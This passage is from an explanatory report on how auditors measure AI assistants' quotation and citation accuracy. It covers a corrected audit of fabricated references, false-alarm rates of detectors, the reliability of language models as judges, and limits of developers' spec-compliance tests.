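Unmarked recollections are even harder to check. If an assistant half remembers a government guide and states its advice as fact, the auditor can't tell from the answer which text to compare it with, or even that the advice came from a text.

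The auditor can avoid this problem by uploading a source, such as a lease, asking questions whose answers are in it, and listing beforehand which sentences will need a mark. This measures how often the assistant omits marks in the test, but not in everyday conversations.

For everyday conversations, two reviewers can at least estimate how many unmarked passages they missed. Suppose one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's passages. If the second reviewer found half of all unmarked passages, the total is about 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious cases.

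### The audit that found phantoms

In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about large language models reported that 17.0 per cent of their citations led to nothing. A reader asked how this figure fitted the audit's breakdown of errors, and the auditor went back to the data. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the figure and replaced it with 0.14 per cent.

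The January audit's software had extracted the references from the text of PDF files, where spaces often disappear. One paper cited a work by its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. The software read the identifier, the word "URL" and the web address after it as a single string, failed to find it and labelled it a hallucination. Of the 154 citations it classified as broken links, 116 had text stuck to the end in this way. Another 208 supposed phantoms matched nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. The software also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which together held a third of the references.

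For the corrected audit, İlter read the references from the source files that the papers' authors had uploaded. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated, a rate of 0.14 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25 per cent). None of the 13 was among the 939 references that the January audit had flagged as phantoms, so that audit had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed every real case. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

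The real fabrications were hard to recognise because most combined parts of genuine publications. One had the correct identifier for a well-known paper called "Self-Refine", but its listed authors were invented and "with GPT-4" had been added to the title. It would have passed a check that the identifier works. The corrected audit's first pass produced 49 candidates, of which only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches, and finding them took a review of 326 doubtful references.

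That review has weaknesses too. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from Claude, nobody checked them independently, and most rest on database records and background knowledge instead of a separate search. But even if all four unresolved references were fabricated, the rate would rise only to 0.19 per cent. The average also doesn't show that two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications.

### Why most alarms can be false

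Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. If 0.14 per cent of 100,000 references are fabricated, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fabrications but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine references will flag 133 fabricated references and about 1,997 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 133 | 7 | 140 |
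| Genuine | 1,997 | 97,863 | 99,860 |
| Total | 2,130 | 97,870 | 100,000 |

Only 133 of the 2,130 flags are right, or about 6 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of fabricated references, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

*sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.13 per cent, or one genuine reference wrongly flagged in every 750. With *f* still at 2 per cent, the same detector would do much better on a more common fault. If 12 per cent of the items were bad, roughly the share of answers in which the EBU found serious misquotations, 87 per cent of its flags would be right.

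An auditor who reported the raw share of flags would put the fabrication rate at 2.13 per cent, about fifteen times the true rate. The auditor can correct this by subtracting *f* from the share of flags and dividing by *s* − *f*, which gives 0.14 per cent. But this works only if the auditor knows *f* very precisely. If *f* were really 2.1 per cent and the auditor assumed 2.0, the corrected estimate would be 0.25 per cent.

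Current tools have a false-flag rate far above 2 per cent. In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on three documents with 104 references. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, such as a wrong title, wrong authors or a faulty identifier.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Genuine references flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
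| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

For most of the tools, about half the flags were correct, but only because almost a third of these references had problems. HalluCiteChecker had the lowest rate of false flags, at 28 per cent. At that rate, it would flag about 28,000 genuine references among the 100,000 above.

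Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and some tools were at a disadvantage. HalRef, for example, is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of conferences. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to errors in reading PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on automated queries. Much the same problems caused errors in the January audit. They recommend using the tools for a first screening and checking the flagged references by hand.

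### Language models as judges

An auditor who can't afford to have people read every paraphrase, summary and translation will use a language model as the judge. How often the model agrees with people depends on the question, the model and the people.

The largest comparison of human and model judgements is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). People and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. They gave the same verdict on 56 per cent of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that people judged from scratch. Agreement rose to 72 per cent on another 4,165 pairs, where people saw GPT-4o's verdict first. Some of that rise may only be because people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown.

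GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, finding no support in 18 per cent of the pairs judged from scratch, compared with their 35 per cent. But the human judges were not always right. One answer said that Taylor Swift had become "less naive" as she matured, and cited an article in which a source calls her "way less naive". The human judge saw no support, while GPT-4o saw partial support, which seems correct. When another person reassessed 537 pairs, their verdicts agreed more closely with GPT-4o's than with the original human judges'. Agreement was still poor in both cases. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original judges.

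Judges can still help compare assistants, because many of their errors average out. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and people ranked the 45 competing systems in a similar order. An auditor could therefore use such a judge to identify which assistant paraphrases best, but should not rely on its verdict alone to accuse an assistant of distorting a particular sentence.

Newer judges do better, at least on simpler questions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several models agreed with one annotator on 80.4 to 90.2 per cent of claims. Two people who labelled 49 claims agreed on 87.8 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the single annotator and rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, because its instructions told it to look for overstatement. A different threshold for "overstated" would give a different error rate, so an auditor has to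 publish the judge's instructions.

A model judge also agrees more closely with experts when it checks one claim at a time. Kartáč and colleagues had students and practitioners of veterinary medicine label 4,068 claims, with three people labeling each one. When Gemini 3.6 Flash checked the claims separately, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average. For overall passage scores, which combined support with potential harm, the correlation was 0.78 when the scores were built from the separate claims and 0.45 when the model was asked for one overall score. Models trained specially for medicine were worse at judging support than general ones. Like the usual score for summaries, the method doesn't cover omissions.

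Auditors usually adjust a judge's instructions until its verdicts match a set of human labels, so the judge can look more accurate than it is until they test it on new examples. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers tuned the instructions on 540 examples using a DeepSeek model as the judge. On 108 new examples, that model's agreement with human labels (kappa) fell from 0.56 to 0.35. A Kimi model with the same instructions stayed at 0.71, so the researchers made it their main judge.

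*Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human labels of faithfulness are also unreliable for individual sentences. In its check of 492 sentences, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a careful annotator on 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the collection, and a smaller model disagreed on up to 29 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 paraphrases were unfaithful, a judge with a 10 per cent error rate would correctly reject 90 of them and wrongly reject 90 of the other 900, so half of its rejections would be wrong.

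### Developers, publishers and independent researchers

Developers have the best access, but their published tests tend to be broad. In March 2026 OpenAI released a test of whether its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 requirements (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent and GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent.

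None of these figures measures whether a model quotes accurately. The announcement doesn't mention a test of quotation, and the tests include fewer than three conversations for each requirement. Under the closest rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should express uncertainty and, when a user wants a text translated or reformatted, change nothing else. Guo and Wolfe themselves call the tests a "low-resolution view" and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

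Outsiders can, however, run the tests and add to them. The instructions for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* include a run on a small model in which the grader used 33 million tokens for 587 conversations, about 57,000 each, largely because it receives the Model Spec every time. A quotation test would be much cheaper, because a tester could upload a lease, ask for clause 9 and check the answer with a string match. OpenAI could add a few hundred such cases at almost no cost and publish the result separately, so that it isn't lost in a general honesty score.

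Publishers hold the originals, including paywalled text and earlier versions of articles, and they know the subject. The EBU's journalists, who worked in 14 languages, could recognise a distorted quotation that a string match would only report as missing. But each publisher can check only what assistants take from its own pages. Publishers also compete with assistants for readers, so they should publish the assistants' answers and their own verdicts for others to check.

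Independent researchers have less at stake and can compare companies. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found consistent gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour. It mainly used each company's own models as judges. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result as a rival's opinion, but a judge may miss the same problems as the model it grades. Researchers also make mistakes, and İlter's correction was possible because the old data and code were still available.

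In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers report results for every behaviour in their rules, before and after release, and describe serious violations. Chan also warns that a company that has to publish its failures may make its rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. A rule such as "use quotation marks only for exact words" is easy to test and would be embarrassing to fail, so a company might prefer to promise only that its assistant represents sources fairly.

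### Missing pages, hidden instructions and changing models

Sources can change after an assistant quotes them. If a newspaper corrects a passage after it was quoted, an exact quotation will no longer pass a string match. The auditor should save the page when collecting the answer, or use an archived copy from that date. İlter had the same problem with renamed preprints. The archive's lookup service gave only the latest title, so the audit also had to compare the original title. Another database blocked automated queries. If a page is behind a paywall, the auditor may need the publisher's help, and should report how many passages remained unchecked.

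Companies also keep many of their instructions private. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's assistant doesn't reveal the exact text of a developer's instructions by default. An auditor who asks for a quotation and gets a paraphrase can't tell whether the model failed or a rule forbade quotation. The assistant is supposed to avoid misleading the user about such a rule, unless the instructions are explicitly confidential. In the Spec's example, a developer allows only metric units, and the assistant tells a user who asked for miles that it can't give them. If the assistant also said when it couldn't quote, the auditor could count these cases separately from model failures. To detect hidden changes, Chan suggests having the hardware sign a statement that lets outsiders verify that the instructions in use match the published ones.

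When an assistant quotes a source from memory, there may be no record to inspect. An auditor can compare a recited poem with the original, but that doesn't show whether the assistant remembered the poem or had just looked it up. An auditor with access to the log of pages the software fetched could tell in most cases.

When the auditor provides the source, they can change a word to test whether the assistant quotes from it. For example, the auditor could upload Lovelace's note with "whatever" changed to "at all" and ask for the sentence about originating anything. If the assistant's quotation says "whatever", it has recited the famous version instead of copying the upload, even though its answer matches what Lovelace wrote.

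Finally, both the models and the rules change between tests. In August 2026, five months after publishing its tests, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The March scores therefore measure compliance with the older rules.

Auditors can tell whether a model has improved by repeating an audit, but only if the audit is large enough. If the share of false quotations falls from 10 to 5 per cent, an auditor needs about 435 quotations in each test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, whereas the BBC's audit of December 2024 had 62 quotations.
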